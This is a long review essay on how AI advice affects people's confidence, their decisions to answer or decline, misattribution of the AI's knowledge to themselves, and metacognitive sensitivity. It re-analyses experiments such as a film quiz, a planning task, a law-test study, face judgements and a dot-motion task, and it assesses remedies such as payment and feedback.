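In the film quiz, people with AI almost never said "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. This would lead them to decline fewer questions, inflate their confidence and, when the advice is bad, make them less accurate. They connect this with what they call epistemia, the tendency to accept AI output because it sounds plausible instead of checking it. A language model usually produces an answer whether or not it has the information needed, and users who rely on it may stop declining questions too.

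The idea of a threshold comes from research on memory. In a model that Koriat and Goldsmith published in 1996, people compare their confidence in their best answer with a criterion, and they answer only if their confidence is higher. They raise the criterion when mistakes have worse consequences.

The model has separate quantities for how sure people are of an answer and how sure they need to be to give it, which is their criterion. If people answer more questions when they have AI, either quantity could have changed. Suppose a woman's confidence in her best answers to six questions is 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and her criterion is 35. She answers three questions and declines three. The table shows what happens if an AI lowers her criterion to 5 or adds 40 points to her confidence in each answer.

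| | Questions answered | Mean confidence in answers given | Mean over all six, counting declined questions as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, criterion 35 | 3 | 50 | 25 |
| Criterion lowered to 5 | 6 | 35 | 35 |
| Criterion still 35, 40 points added | 6 | 75 | 75 |

Either change stops her from saying "I don't know", but the two have opposite effects on her average confidence in the answers she gives. A lower threshold for answering reduces it, because she also gives answers she is less sure of. A lower threshold alone therefore can't explain why the people who used AI were surer of their answers.

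It could raise an average that counts declined questions as zero, as the last column shows, and the film quiz's averages may count them that way. But people without AI declined too few questions for this to explain more than about 6 points of the 46-point gap between the groups (own calculation).

The accuracy results support the same conclusion. Someone who lowers her threshold for answering still gives every answer she would have given before and adds some guesses, so her number of right answers can't fall. In the film quiz it fell because some people replaced their own right answers with the AI's, which a change in threshold doesn't cause.

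A lower threshold also isn't needed to explain why people stopped declining to answer. Their confidence averaged about 76, so most of their answers would have met any threshold they were likely to have used before. The woman in the example answers all six questions once the AI has raised her confidence, even though her threshold hasn't changed.

Marcoccia and colleagues may mean, more broadly, that people need less evidence to feel sure when they have a fluent answer in front of them. That would explain the rise in confidence, but it would be a change in how people judge their own knowledge. The confidence they require before answering could still be the same.

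The payments in the quiz allow a rough test of the two explanations. Participants who could win or lose 10 cents on each answer, and got nothing for declining, would earn the most by answering only when they were more than 50% sure. If the AI had lowered people's threshold for answering and left their confidence at around 30%, the payments should have made them go back to saying "I don't know" much more often. If it had raised their confidence to about 75%, the payments should have made little difference, because their confidence in most answers would already have been above 50%.

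Across the three experiments with payments, people with AI declined to answer at most 6 percentage points more often when money was at stake. This small difference favours the explanation that AI raised people's confidence over the explanation that it lowered their threshold for answering.

The test is weak, though, because people without AI hardly responded to the payments either. In the experiment that measured confidence, theirs averaged 38 when money was at stake, so they should have declined most of the questions, but they declined 21%. People without AI also often declined when they had nothing to lose by guessing. Something besides money evidently affects when people answer, perhaps a reluctance to look foolish or a feeling that they should attempt the questions in a quiz.

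None of this rules out a lower threshold as an additional effect. An AI could make people much more confident and also slightly more willing to submit answers they doubt. The quiz can't separate these effects because it recorded what people chose to submit, and the published averages don't link individual ratings to individual decisions.

In a better experiment, everyone would give their best answer to every question, rate their confidence in it, and then choose whether to submit it. Researchers could then compare how often people with and without AI submit answers at each level of confidence. If a ready answer lowers the threshold for answering, people with AI will submit a larger share of the answers they rate at 20. If AI only makes people surer, both groups will submit the same share of those answers, but people with AI will rate fewer answers that low.

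## Mistaking the AI's knowledge for one's own

People who get answers from an AI may come to feel that they knew those answers themselves. Suppose a woman solves ten logic puzzles with a chatbot that supplies most of the solutions. Afterwards she remembers the solutions better than where they came from. She thinks the puzzles went well, so she concludes that she is good at logic. Psychologists call this misattribution, because she credits her own ability for the chatbot's work. Wrong answers could mislead her about her ability just as much as right ones, as long as nobody tells her they are wrong.

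Misattribution should mainly affect how good people think they are at a kind of task, whereas most of the experiments on wrong advice measured how sure they were of a particular answer. In the film quiz, a man could be 76% sure what car Monica drives because the AI had named one, and still think he knows nothing about Italian comedies. His confidence in the answer would come from trusting the AI. Misattribution would show up only if he also expected to do better on film questions without the AI than he had before.

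The two kinds of confidence can also lead to different mistakes. Someone who is too sure of one answer may not check it, while someone who overrates their own ability may turn down help they need or take an exam without revising.

### Internet search

Research on this idea predates chatbots. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reported nine experiments on how looking things up affects people's view of their own knowledge. Some participants searched the internet for explanations, such as why golf balls have dimples. They then rated how well they could answer questions that called for explanations on unrelated subjects, such as the weather, and gave themselves higher ratings than people who hadn't searched. Their searches hadn't covered those subjects, so the higher ratings were almost certainly a mistake. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for time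 spent and content read, and it appeared even when searches found nothing useful.

An article from the British Psychological Society suggests a more innocent explanation. Its writer looked up the golf-ball question and didn't feel like an authority on American food afterwards, but did feel able to become knowledgeable about it with a click. People who have just searched may be rating what they could quickly find out rather than what they already know, which is a reasonable estimate if they have a phone with them.

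Fisher and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking participants how active their brains would be while they answered the unrelated questions. People who had searched expected more brain activity, which having a phone can't explain. In another experiment, the researchers found that the effect wasn't explained by participants misunderstanding the rating question.

These results don't quite fit the story of the woman and her puzzles. The participants rated themselves on subjects they had not looked up, so they could not have forgotten where a particular answer came from. Fisher and colleagues describe the error more broadly, as mistaking access to information for personal understanding. People who have just found answers easily may feel knowledgeable in general.

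Reading the answers alone doesn't seem to produce the full effect. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, repeated the finding in four experiments, where people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Using a chatbot falls somewhere between searching and reading. Users ask a question, as they would with a search engine, but they get a finished answer instead of choosing from a list of pages. Chatbots therefore may not have the same effect as search engines.

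### Planning events with a chatbot

Clara Colombatto, Sean Rintel and Lev Tankelevitch looked for a similar effect with AI in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. In their second experiment, 300 people each planned four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event. For the second and third events only, 146 randomly chosen participants received a plan written by GPT-4. The other 154 planned all four alone. Before and after planning each event, participants rated their confidence in planning it and their confidence in the AI's information, both from 1 to 7.

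The researchers' figures don't show that receiving advice raised people's confidence in themselves on average. Among people who started with average confidence, those with and without advice gave practically identical ratings afterwards (p = .999). The researchers still conclude that advice made people more confident in themselves. They base this on the finding that people's final ratings followed their first ratings a little less closely if they had received advice (p = .042).

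This means advice had opposite effects on hesitant and confident people. Someone who began one standard deviation less confident than average ended up about 0.11 standard deviations surer with advice than without it, while someone who began one standard deviation more confident than average ended up about 0.11 standard deviations less sure (own calculation). Both changes are small and could be sensible. Plans written with advice covered 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for plans written alone. A hesitant planner therefore had some reason to feel better about the result, and a confident one may have noticed steps she would have forgotten.

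Participants' confidence in the AI rose on average when they received its advice. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch acknowledge that people gave the AI some of the credit.

The last event is a better test of misattribution because everyone planned it alone. If people had mistaken the AI's planning skill for their own, those who had received its advice should have been more confident going into this event, but they weren't. People's confidence in their own planning fell slightly between the first event and the last, with no sign that it fell less among those who had received advice (p = .997).

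More extensive use of the AI might have had an effect. Participants received advice on only two events, and the events had little in common, so doing well on a dinner party may have given them little reason to expect to do well on a team-building retreat. They also couldn't write their own questions to the AI, which would matter if searching inflates people's view of their knowledge partly because they do the asking.

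In the researchers' first experiment, participants chose whether to ask for advice, and self-confidence rose most among those who declined it. Misattribution predicts the opposite, but those who declined were more confident to begin with and had just shown themselves that they could write a plan alone. The second experiment avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the advice at random.

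The planning task also provides little evidence about wrong advice. The researchers had removed three important steps from each AI plan without telling anyone. People who saw the advice put back 17.9% of the missing steps, while people who worked alone included 24.7%. So the advice made omissions somewhat more common, but people without it also left out about three-quarters of these steps. Because every AI plan had gaps, the experiment can't show whether people would have been less confident after faulty advice than after complete advice.

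### Estimating a score earned with AI

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked people directly how well they thought they had done. The 246 participants answered 20 logical-reasoning questions from the American Law School Admission Test and had to send ChatGPT at least one message per question. On average they got 12.98 questions right but thought they had got 16.50 right, an overestimate of about 3.5. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who answered the same questions without AI averaged 9.45.

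A participant who thinks ChatGPT is nearly always right and copies its answers will expect a high score, even if she has a modest view of her own ability. She is overestimating ChatGPT, so her expectation doesn't by itself show that she has mistaken the AI's reasoning for her own.

The researchers collected the figures needed to tell these explanations apart, but they don't use them that way. Before and after the test, participants estimated how many questions they would get right with the AI, how many without it, and how many the AI would get right on its own.

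| Estimated number right, out of 20 | Before the test | After the test | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant with AI | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| Participant without AI | 11.64 | 11.61 | 9.45 (people in the earlier study) |
| AI alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |

Participants' estimate of what they could do without the AI did not change, while their estimate of the AI rose by more than a point. If they had mistaken the AI's ability for their own, the first estimate should have risen. If anything, they gave the AI too much credit. After the test, they thought it had added about 4.9 points to their score (16.50 − 11.61), but judging by the earlier study, it added about 3.5 (12.98 − 9.45).

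The averages for the AI alone need some caution. The answers vary more than a scale that stops at 20 allows, so a few participants must have typed in impossible numbers. But the estimate also rose in two groups without this problem, the 81 people who got exactly 14 or exactly 16 questions right. Their combined average rose from about 16.4 to 17.8 (own calculation).

The finding that people's estimates of their unaided ability did not change has weaknesses too. Participants had answered the same question less than an hour earlier and may have repeated their answers. They also never took a test without the AI, so their real unaided ability can only be estimated from a different group of people. Still, this is the experiment's most direct evidence on misattribution, and it suggests that most of the overestimate came from thinking too highly of ChatGPT, not from participants mistaking its knowledge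 for their own.

Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, describes a second experiment by the same researchers. It had 452 participants, some of whom worked without AI, and anyone who estimated their own score correctly earned a bonus. People with AI again scored higher than people without it and again overestimated their scores. The bonus makes carelessness a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the overestimates came from trust in the AI or from misattribution, because someone who believes that ChatGPT is nearly always right will give a high estimate with or without a bonus.

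The researchers suggest that part of the cause may be the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. A clear solution from a chatbot could leave readers feeling that they had followed the logic and could do it themselves next time. This explanation is plausible, and the illusion would be a kind of misattribution. But the illusion should also have raised participants' estimates of what they could do alone, which didn't happen in the first experiment.

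The researchers also studied the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most, in both experiments. In their statistical model, the effect disappeared among people who used AI. This may be weak evidence about whether people know their own ability. Everyone used the same chatbot, and 136 of the 246 participants in the first experiment scored 14, 15 or 16. These scores mostly measure ChatGPT's performance, so they can't show which participants were good at logic.

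### Taking credit and assigning blame

In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) gave 342 undergraduates at one Chinese university 24 multiple-choice questions on reasoning, reading data and judging whether information was credible, and asked them who deserved the credit for their answers. The students first answered alone and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One group then answered again without help. A second group discussed each question with ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) before giving a final answer and a new confidence rating. A third group did the same, with a short reflection exercise added as a remedy.

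Comparing the first two groups is a fairly good test of claim (c), that a person's confidence rises after receiving the advice, because the students who worked alone also answered twice but saw nothing in between. Confidence rose from 67.2 to 76.1 among students who used ChatGPT freely and from 66.9 to 68.4 among those who worked alone, a final difference of 7.7 points. However, the averages combine students who kept their first answer with students who switched, and right advice with wrong.

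It is much harder to say whether the rise was justified, because the figures Ren reports can't all be correct. Ren reports that 72.4% of the final answers were right with free use of ChatGPT and 65.8% without it, which would mean that accuracy rose almost as much as confidence and the calibration gap barely changed, from about +3 to +4. But out of every 100 questions, ChatGPT was right on about 66 and wrong on 34. Students' final answers matched its recommendation on 59, including 21 on which it was wrong, so they were right to follow it on only 38. Even if they had been right every time they rejected a wrong recommendation, which would add 13, they would have scored about 51%, far below the reported 72.4% (own calculation).

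These students were overconfident by about 25 points if the true figure was near 51%, but well calibrated if it was near 72%. The confidence averages are consistent with one another, so the rise in confidence may well be real, but an error this large makes the whole paper less trustworthy.

After each final answer, students learned whether it was right and rated how much the result was due to their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task. Ren combined these ratings into a score for attribution bias. Students got a high score if they took credit for right answers and blamed the AI or the task for wrong ones. Among the 228 students with ChatGPT, those with higher scores accepted wrong advice more often (r = .34).

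That correlation could arise even if every student judged the causes accurately. Suppose a student chooses the right answer, switches to a wrong one on ChatGPT's advice, and then learns that her first answer was right. If she blames ChatGPT, her bias score goes up, even though ChatGPT did cause the mistake. Students who accept a lot of wrong advice make more mistakes of this kind, so they should blame ChatGPT more.

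Blaming the AI is also evidence against the idea that people lose track of who contributed what. A student can't hold ChatGPT responsible for a wrong answer unless she remembers that it supplied the answer. If she then takes credit for right answers that ChatGPT also supplied, she is flattering herself, not forgetting where they came from. This distinction matters in practice because reminding people where their answers came from might help someone who has forgotten but probably wouldn't help someone who knows and takes the credit anyway.

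Ren did collect more direct evidence on whether students lost track, by asking them after each question how much the AI had influenced their answer. Among students who used ChatGPT freely, these ratings correlated only weakly with whether the final answer matched the AI's (r = .24). But a student whose answer matched may have already thought of it herself, in which case she was right to report little influence.

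Ren also concludes that these students underestimated their reliance on ChatGPT. The calculation compares each student's standing among all the ChatGPT users on two measures, reported influence and matching answers. It can therefore show that one group reported less influence than another for the same behaviour, but not that students reported less influence than the AI really had.

### Testing people without the AI

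A test of unaided ability would settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then ask them to predict how many new questions they could answer alone, and finally have them answer those questions. If people mistake the AI's knowledge for their own, those who had used AI should predict higher scores than those who hadn't, but not achieve them. People who merely trust the AI have no reason to predict higher scores for themselves.

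The unaided test is necessary because practising with AI might also change how well people do without it. If they learn from its explanations, they could be right to predict a higher score. If they learn less because the AI did the work, even an unchanged prediction could be too high.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence stayed closer to the AI's even after they went back to working alone. Taking credit for the AI's work can't fully explain this, because some very confident people became less confident.

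A school experiment by Bastani and colleagues comes closer to the needed test. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that pupils who practised mathematics with an unrestricted version of GPT scored 48% higher during practice than pupils without it, but 17% lower in a later exam that everyone took without AI. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues note in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) that these pupils hadn't noticed the decline.

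Pupils who didn't notice a decline and expected to do as well as the others would have been overconfident even if the AI hadn't made them more confident. They may have mistaken the AI's successes during practice for their own progress. They may also have assumed, as anyone might, that doing a lot of practice questions had prepared them.

None of these experiments tested whether wrong advice makes people overrate themselves, but the film quiz would be easy to adapt for this. Participants would answer the first six questions with an AI that was nearly always right, an AI that was nearly always wrong, or no AI. They would then predict how many of six new film questions they would get right on their own, and answer them. If nobody learned their results before making the prediction, misattribution should raise predictions about equally in both AI groups, since neither would know how good its advice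 had been. Half of the participants could instead learn their results first. Of that half, those who had received wrong answers would have no success to take credit for, so their predictions should fall.

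## Whether confidence still separates right decisions from wrong ones

People who work with an AI have to decide, for each answer, whether to ask for its advice, override it or send the case to someone else for review. They base these choices partly on how confident they feel. To choose well, they need metacognitive sensitivity, which means being more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. In a review of research on confidence, Fleming gives the example of a student who wrongly thinks she knows a topic well, stops studying to go out with friends, and does worse than she expected on the exam.

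### Choosing which decisions to recheck

Suppose a team makes 100 decisions with AI help and gets 20 of them wrong. A colleague has time to recheck 30, so she picks the 30 the team felt least sure about. The more likely wrong decisions are than right ones to be among those 30, the more errors she will find.

| Wrong answers, compared with right ones, are | Errors among the 30 | Right answers among the 30 | Errors missed |
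|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be in the group | 6 (on average) | 24 | 14 |
| Twice as likely to be in the group | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| All in the group | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose a person makes 100 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and a colleague rechecks the 30 made with low confidence. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the colleague will find no more errors on average than in a random sample of 30. If the low-confidence group instead contains half of the wrong decisions and a quarter of the right ones, the colleague will find 10 errors. Finding that many by rechecking decisions at random would take about 50 rechecks on average.

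The team's average confidence makes no difference here. If an AI made them 15 points surer of every answer, the same 30 decisions would be at the bottom of the list. The increase would matter if the team instead rechecked everything rated below 70, because an answer that used to get 60 would now get 75 and not be rechecked.

Mistakes that come from wrong advice may be harder to find than other mistakes. Suppose 10 of the 20 mistakes are the team's own and are twice as likely as right answers to be in the low-confidence group. The other 10 come from following wrong AI advice, and the team is as confident in them as in its right answers. The colleague would then find about five of the team's own mistakes but only about three of those that came from the AI.

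### Deciding together

When a person and an AI disagree, one simple rule is to go with whichever is more confident. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 64, both are wrong on 4, and they disagree on 32. If their confidence carries no information, the rule is no better than tossing a coin. They get 16 of the 32 right, for a total of 80, the same as either would get alone. If the more confident one is right in three-quarters of the disagreements, the total rises to 88.

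Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, argue that an AI should tell people how confident it is in each answer and how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They propose ways to test this but report no experiment of their own, and draw on earlier experiments with pairs of people. In one, by Bahrami and colleagues, two people each judged which of two displays of striped patches contained the odd one. Pairs who were about equally good at the task gained from combining their judgements, and the results fitted a model in which they told each other how sure they were. When one person was much better than the other, the pair did worse than the better person alone. Pescetelli and colleagues later found that pairs with higher average sensitivity gained more from working together.

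*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with artificial advisers that differed in this respect. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, judged which way it was drifting, and rated their confidence. They then saw an adviser's judgement and confidence and gave a final answer. Each participant made 54 decisions with each of seven advisers. One adviser was about as accurate as the participant, but its confidence closely tracked whether it was right.

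In the first experiment, which had 46 participants, this adviser raised people's accuracy by 11 percentage points, although it was no better at the task than they were. Zonca and colleagues calculated that an ideal decision-maker with the same information would have gained another 8 points. The size of this shortfall varied widely between people and was linked to their own sensitivity and calibration. This makes sense, because comparing the adviser's confidence with one's own helps only if both reflect how likely each answer is to be right.

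Li and colleagues worry that joint decisions will suffer if people's confidence moves towards the AI's, because if both always report similar confidence, nobody can tell which of them should decide a given case. But their experiment measured average confidence. A woman whose average moves from 72 to 80 could still be surer of her right answers than of her wrong ones, and her confidence would still help her decide when to overrule the AI. The worry would be justified if her confidence came to match the AI's on each question.

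### What meta-d′ measures

The difference between a person's average confidence when right and when wrong also depends on how the person uses the scale. Someone who rates every right answer 80 and every wrong one 70 will have a small difference, even though the ratings separate the two perfectly. Meta-d′ is designed to avoid this problem.

It builds on an older measure, d′, which concerns the answers themselves. Suppose each face a woman sees gives her an impression of how real it looks. Real faces give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, so some synthetic faces look more real than some real ones. d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero she can't tell the faces apart, and at 3 she almost always can.

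If a person bases her confidence on how clear each impression is, she will tend to be surer when she is right. Her d′ determines how strong that tendency should be. Meta-d′ is calculated from her confidence ratings, and is the d′ that someone with perfect self-monitoring would need to produce them. If her d′ and meta-d′ are both 1, her confidence uses all the information that went into her answers. If her meta-d′ is only 0.5, some of that information has been lost, and if it is zero, her confidence is useless for finding her mistakes.

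Researchers often divide meta-d′ by d′, because people who are better at a task can more easily tell when they are wrong. This ratio is important for studying bad advice, which usually makes people less accurate and so could lower their metacognitive sensitivity even if they monitor themselves as well as before. For this reason, *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends the meta-d′ approach, and advises researchers who can't use it to be cautious when comparing conditions with different accuracy.

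### Sensitivity after AI advice

Pearson and colleagues calculated meta-d′ in their experiment with real and synthetic faces, where half of the guidance was wrong. The 295 participants believed the guidance came either from an AI or from other people.

| Source of the guidance | d′ | Meta-d′ | 95% confidence interval for meta-d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.18 |
| AI | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.18 |

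Confidence carried some information about whether decisions were right, since meta-d′ was above zero with both AI and human guidance. But meta-d′ was only about 15% of d′ with AI guidance and about 10% with human guidance (own calculation). Pearson and colleagues point out that people were right more often when they were more confident, but their conclusion that participants could reflect on their judgements effectively seems too generous.

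Under the standard model, someone with a meta-d′ of 0.13 would be surer of a right answer than of a wrong one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and about 64% for someone with a meta-d′ of 0.87. In the example of the team with 20 errors, a meta-d′ of 0.13 would raise the average number of errors the colleague finds only from 6 to about 6.4, while a meta-d′ of 0.87 would raise it to about 9 (own calculations).

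The low values don't show that AI advice damages self-monitoring. They were about as low with human guidance, and the intervals overlap so much that we can conclude little from the small difference. Pearson and colleagues also had no group that judged the faces without guidance, so people may be just as bad at recognising their mistakes on these faces when they work alone.

Maier and colleagues compared sensitivity between people assigned to an AI assistant and people assigned to work without one. They calculated how often a person would give a higher confidence rating to one of their right test answers than to one of their wrong ones. The average was 70% with AI and 75% without it. That difference could easily be chance, but the experiment could also have missed a substantial effect, because the plausible range runs from a fall of 14 points with AI to a rise of 4 (own calculation). They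 had to leave out nearly half of each group because those people had got every answer right or every answer wrong, which left nothing to compare.

Confidence was only weakly related to accuracy in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. An answer rated 10 points higher in confidence had 22% higher odds of being right. If answers rated 60 were right half the time, answers rated 90 would be right about 64% of the time (own calculation). A perfectly calibrated person would be right on 60% of the answers they rated 60 and 90% of those they rated 90.

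The puzzle result seems to conflict with Shaw and Nave's other finding, that people were as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Both can be true if people's confidence depended on how hard they found a puzzle, or on how good they were at puzzles generally, and not on whether the chatbot had misled them. Their confidence ratings would then help a reviewer find ordinary mistakes but not the ones caused by bad advice, much like the ratings from the team that got half its errors from the AI.

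### When confidence and correctness don't match

Sensitivity matters only if people act on their confidence. Ma and colleagues' first study provides evidence that they do. Its 94 participants each predicted the incomes of 20 people and rated their confidence before seeing an AI's prediction, which was right for 15 of the 20. The researchers called an answer matched if the participant was confident and right, or unsure and wrong, and mismatched otherwise. They then looked at the cases where the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer.

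People's final decisions were wrong more often when confidence and correctness were mismatched. Ma and colleagues take this as support for their view that such a mismatch leads people to rely on AI at the wrong times.

The result follows almost automatically if people keep answers they feel sure of and give up answers they doubt. There are only two possible answers, income above or below $50,000, so when the person and the AI disagree, one of them must be right. When they disagree, someone who always followed her confidence would be right in every matched case. She would be wrong in every mismatched case, because she would keep her confident mistakes and give up her hesitant right answers. The higher error rate is therefore good evidence that people use their confidence to choose between their own answer and the AI's, but it doesn't show that poor self-monitoring is common or that AI causes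 it.

Ma and colleagues also calculated each person's expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. People with larger errors made more wrong decisions after both right advice (ρ = 0.40) and wrong advice (ρ = 0.34). But both correlations could reflect skill at the task. The confidence scale started at 50%, so someone who was right only half the time would look overconfident if she reported anything above the minimum. She would also make more wrong decisions whatever the AI advised. The second correlation is also imprecise because each participant saw only five wrong predictions.

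### Confidence in oneself and confidence in the AI

Someone who has followed wrong advice without noticing it was wrong may become more confident in her own judgement or in the AI's. In the first case she will reject more of the AI's later advice, whether it is good or bad, and in the second she will accept more of it.

Suppose a person disagrees with an AI on 100 questions, each with two possible answers. The AI is right on 60 and she is right on the other 40, but she can't tell which questions she got right.

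| Share of the AI's answers she accepts | Good advice rejected | Bad advice accepted | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42 | 12 | 54 |
| 50% | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 80% | 12 | 32 | 44 |

With this AI, she does better by trusting it more, even if her trust comes from mistakes she never noticed. If the AI were right in only 40 of the disagreements, she would get 56 wrong by accepting 80% of its answers and 46 wrong by accepting 30%. In either case, a general change in confidence reduces one kind of error and increases the other. She can reduce both only by getting better at telling when the AI is right.

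Several experiments support the first half of this account, that people who are sure of themselves reject advice. Li and colleagues cite work by Chong and colleagues in which people accepted an AI's predictions more often when they had less confidence in themselves. In Soleimanof and Neufeld's experiment on predicting another player's gift, highly confident people moved towards the AI's estimate less often.

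In a study by Zonca and colleagues, participants gave their own confidence too much weight compared with the adviser's, which made their decisions less accurate than they could have been. On average, they moved only 36% of the way from their own answer towards the adviser's. With an adviser that was 20 points more accurate than they were, their accuracy rose by 16 points, but an ideal decision-maker would have gained another 12.

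The evidence is more mixed on whether confidence in the AI leads people to accept both good and bad advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow faulty advice, but they filled in the trust questionnaire afterwards. Ma and colleagues ran a better test, showing the AI's confidence to only some participants. Those who saw it were less often wrong after bad advice but more often wrong after good advice, and their overall accuracy did not clearly change. Ma and colleagues suggest that seeing the confidence percentages reminded people that the AI was uncertain, so they relied on it less whether its advice was good or bad.

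Pearson and colleagues found a different pattern. At the end of the study, participants said whether they had always used the guidance, sometimes used it, or read it without using it.

| Reported use of the guidance | Followed right guidance (of 40) | Followed wrong guidance (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 29.6 | 20.1 | 62% |
| Sometimes | 30.8 | 17.1 | 67% |
| Not at all | 29.6 | 14.0 | 70% |

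People who said they always used the guidance followed more of the wrong guidance than people who said they ignored it, but no more of the right guidance. So relying on it seems to have only hurt their decisions. The comparison may be misleading, though, because people who were good at judging faces had less reason to use the guidance.

People also misjudged how much they relied on the guidance. Those who said they always used it followed it on only about 50 of the 80 faces. Those who said they never used it were correct on 74% of faces when the guidance was right and 65% when it was wrong, so it probably influenced them too.

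Attitudes to AI showed a similar pattern. Participants who disagreed more strongly with negative statements about AI, such as that it is sinister, had a lower d′ when the guidance came from an AI. Pearson and colleagues calculated d′ by comparing how often people followed right and wrong guidance, so it measures how well people told good advice from bad, although they describe the lower d′ as a reduced ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones. People with fewer worries about AI were therefore less selective about its advice, but there was no clear sign that they followed more of it overall. Here too, participants answered the questionnaire after the task, so their attitudes could partly result from how they had used the guidance.

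*Knowing (not) to know* reports two experiments in which experts made a series of predictions and could delegate each one to an AI. The researchers first gave some of the experts explanations of how the AI worked. Those experts' confidence then matched their performance more closely, and they delegated more predictions. The paper attributes the increase in delegation to their better self-knowledge, but the explanations could also have increased it by improving the experts' opinion of the AI.

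### Over many decisions

Most of this evidence compares different people, or different decisions by the same people. It doesn't show what happens to someone's reliance on AI after wrong advice has made them more confident. Neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues followed their participants beyond a single short session, so nobody knows whether the people in the film quiz turned to AI more readily for their next question.

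Some indirect evidence suggests that unnoticed mistakes would lead people to accept more AI advice of every kind. The law-test participants who used ChatGPT came to think more highly of the AI, while their estimate of themselves stayed the same. If this is typical, people should become more willing to accept its advice. But those participants made no further decisions that could show whether this happens.

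In the experiments that do cover many decisions, participants usually learn whether they were right. Over two sessions, Zonca and colleagues' participants made 378 decisions with advice and got feedback after each one. Their use of an adviser stabilized after about 18 decisions. They relied more on accurate advisers than on inaccurate ones, but they still gave good advice too little weight.

Feedback can also make people doubt themselves when the AI is at fault. According to Li and colleagues, Chong and colleagues found that people lost confidence in themselves when an AI became less accurate. The worse advice led to more joint mistakes, which people took partly as a sign of their own ability. People with less confidence in themselves accept more of an AI's predictions, so an AI that gets worse could make its users more likely to follow it.

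## Ways to bring confidence back into line with accuracy

A remedy for misplaced confidence can help people make fewer mistakes, or make them less sure of the wrong answers they still give. The second effect is useful too, because someone who doubts a wrong answer may go back and check it. Most researchers have measured mistakes more carefully than confidence.

A remedy can reduce the number of wrong decisions while raising average confidence in those that remain. Suppose a woman makes 20 wrong decisions with AI help and rates her confidence at 50 for ten of them and 90 for the other ten. A warning persuades her to recheck every answer she rated below 70, and she corrects the ten mistakes she doubted. She now makes half as many mistakes, but her average confidence in them has risen from 70 to 90, although she is no surer of any answer than before. A different warning might lower all her ratings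 by 20 points. That would reduce her confidence in her mistakes without preventing any, and it would reduce her confidence in her right answers by the same amount.

A good test therefore gives the remedy to a randomly chosen group and compares everyone's confidence on the same trials with faulty advice, whether or not they caught the error, but few experiments do this.

### Payment and feedback

Shaw and Nave combined bonuses with feedback in their third puzzle experiment. They randomly chose 238 of the 450 participants to receive 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after every puzzle whether their answer was right. The other 212 received neither bonuses nor feedback. The first two rows of the table cover only the trials on which people opened the chat.

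| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct on accurate trials | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct on faulty trials | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People with bonuses and feedback overrode wrong advice more than twice as often and also followed slightly more of the right advice. This result is unusually good, because remedies that make people reject bad advice often make them reject good advice too.

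But accuracy improved most on the one puzzle that each person solved without the chatbot, rising by 22 points, compared with 15 on puzzles where the chatbot gave wrong advice. Bonuses and feedback seem to have made people better at the puzzles in general, perhaps because they thought harder. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 12 points without bonuses and feedback (42.4% to 30.7%) and by 19 points with them (64.2% to 45.5%). The difference between those two drops could be due to chance, but there is no sign that bonuses and feedback made wrong advice less harmful.

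Confidence hardly changed with bonuses and feedback. It was lower by an estimated 0.12 standard deviations, or about 3 points on the 100-point scale (own estimate), and even that could be chance (p = .066). The calibration gap shrank by about 17 points, about 14 of them because accuracy improved. A 3-point fall in confidence is small for people who learned from feedback that more than a third of their answers were wrong, although they gave their first rating before any feedback. Shaw and Nave don't report how bonuses and feedback affected confidence on faulty trials alone.

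Everyone who got bonuses also got feedback, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Marcoccia and colleagues tested money without feedback in their second film experiment, where some participants could win or lose 10 cents on each answer.

| | Percentage correct | Mean confidence | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28 | 29.6 | +2 |
| No AI, money at stake | 33 | 37.7 | +5 |
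| AI, no money at stake | 10 | 75.9 | +66 |
| AI, money at stake | 17 | 73.5 | +57 |

Among people with AI, money narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by about 9 points, 7 of which came from higher accuracy (own calculation). The small fall in confidence could easily be chance (p = .274). Among people without AI, money raised confidence by 8 points.

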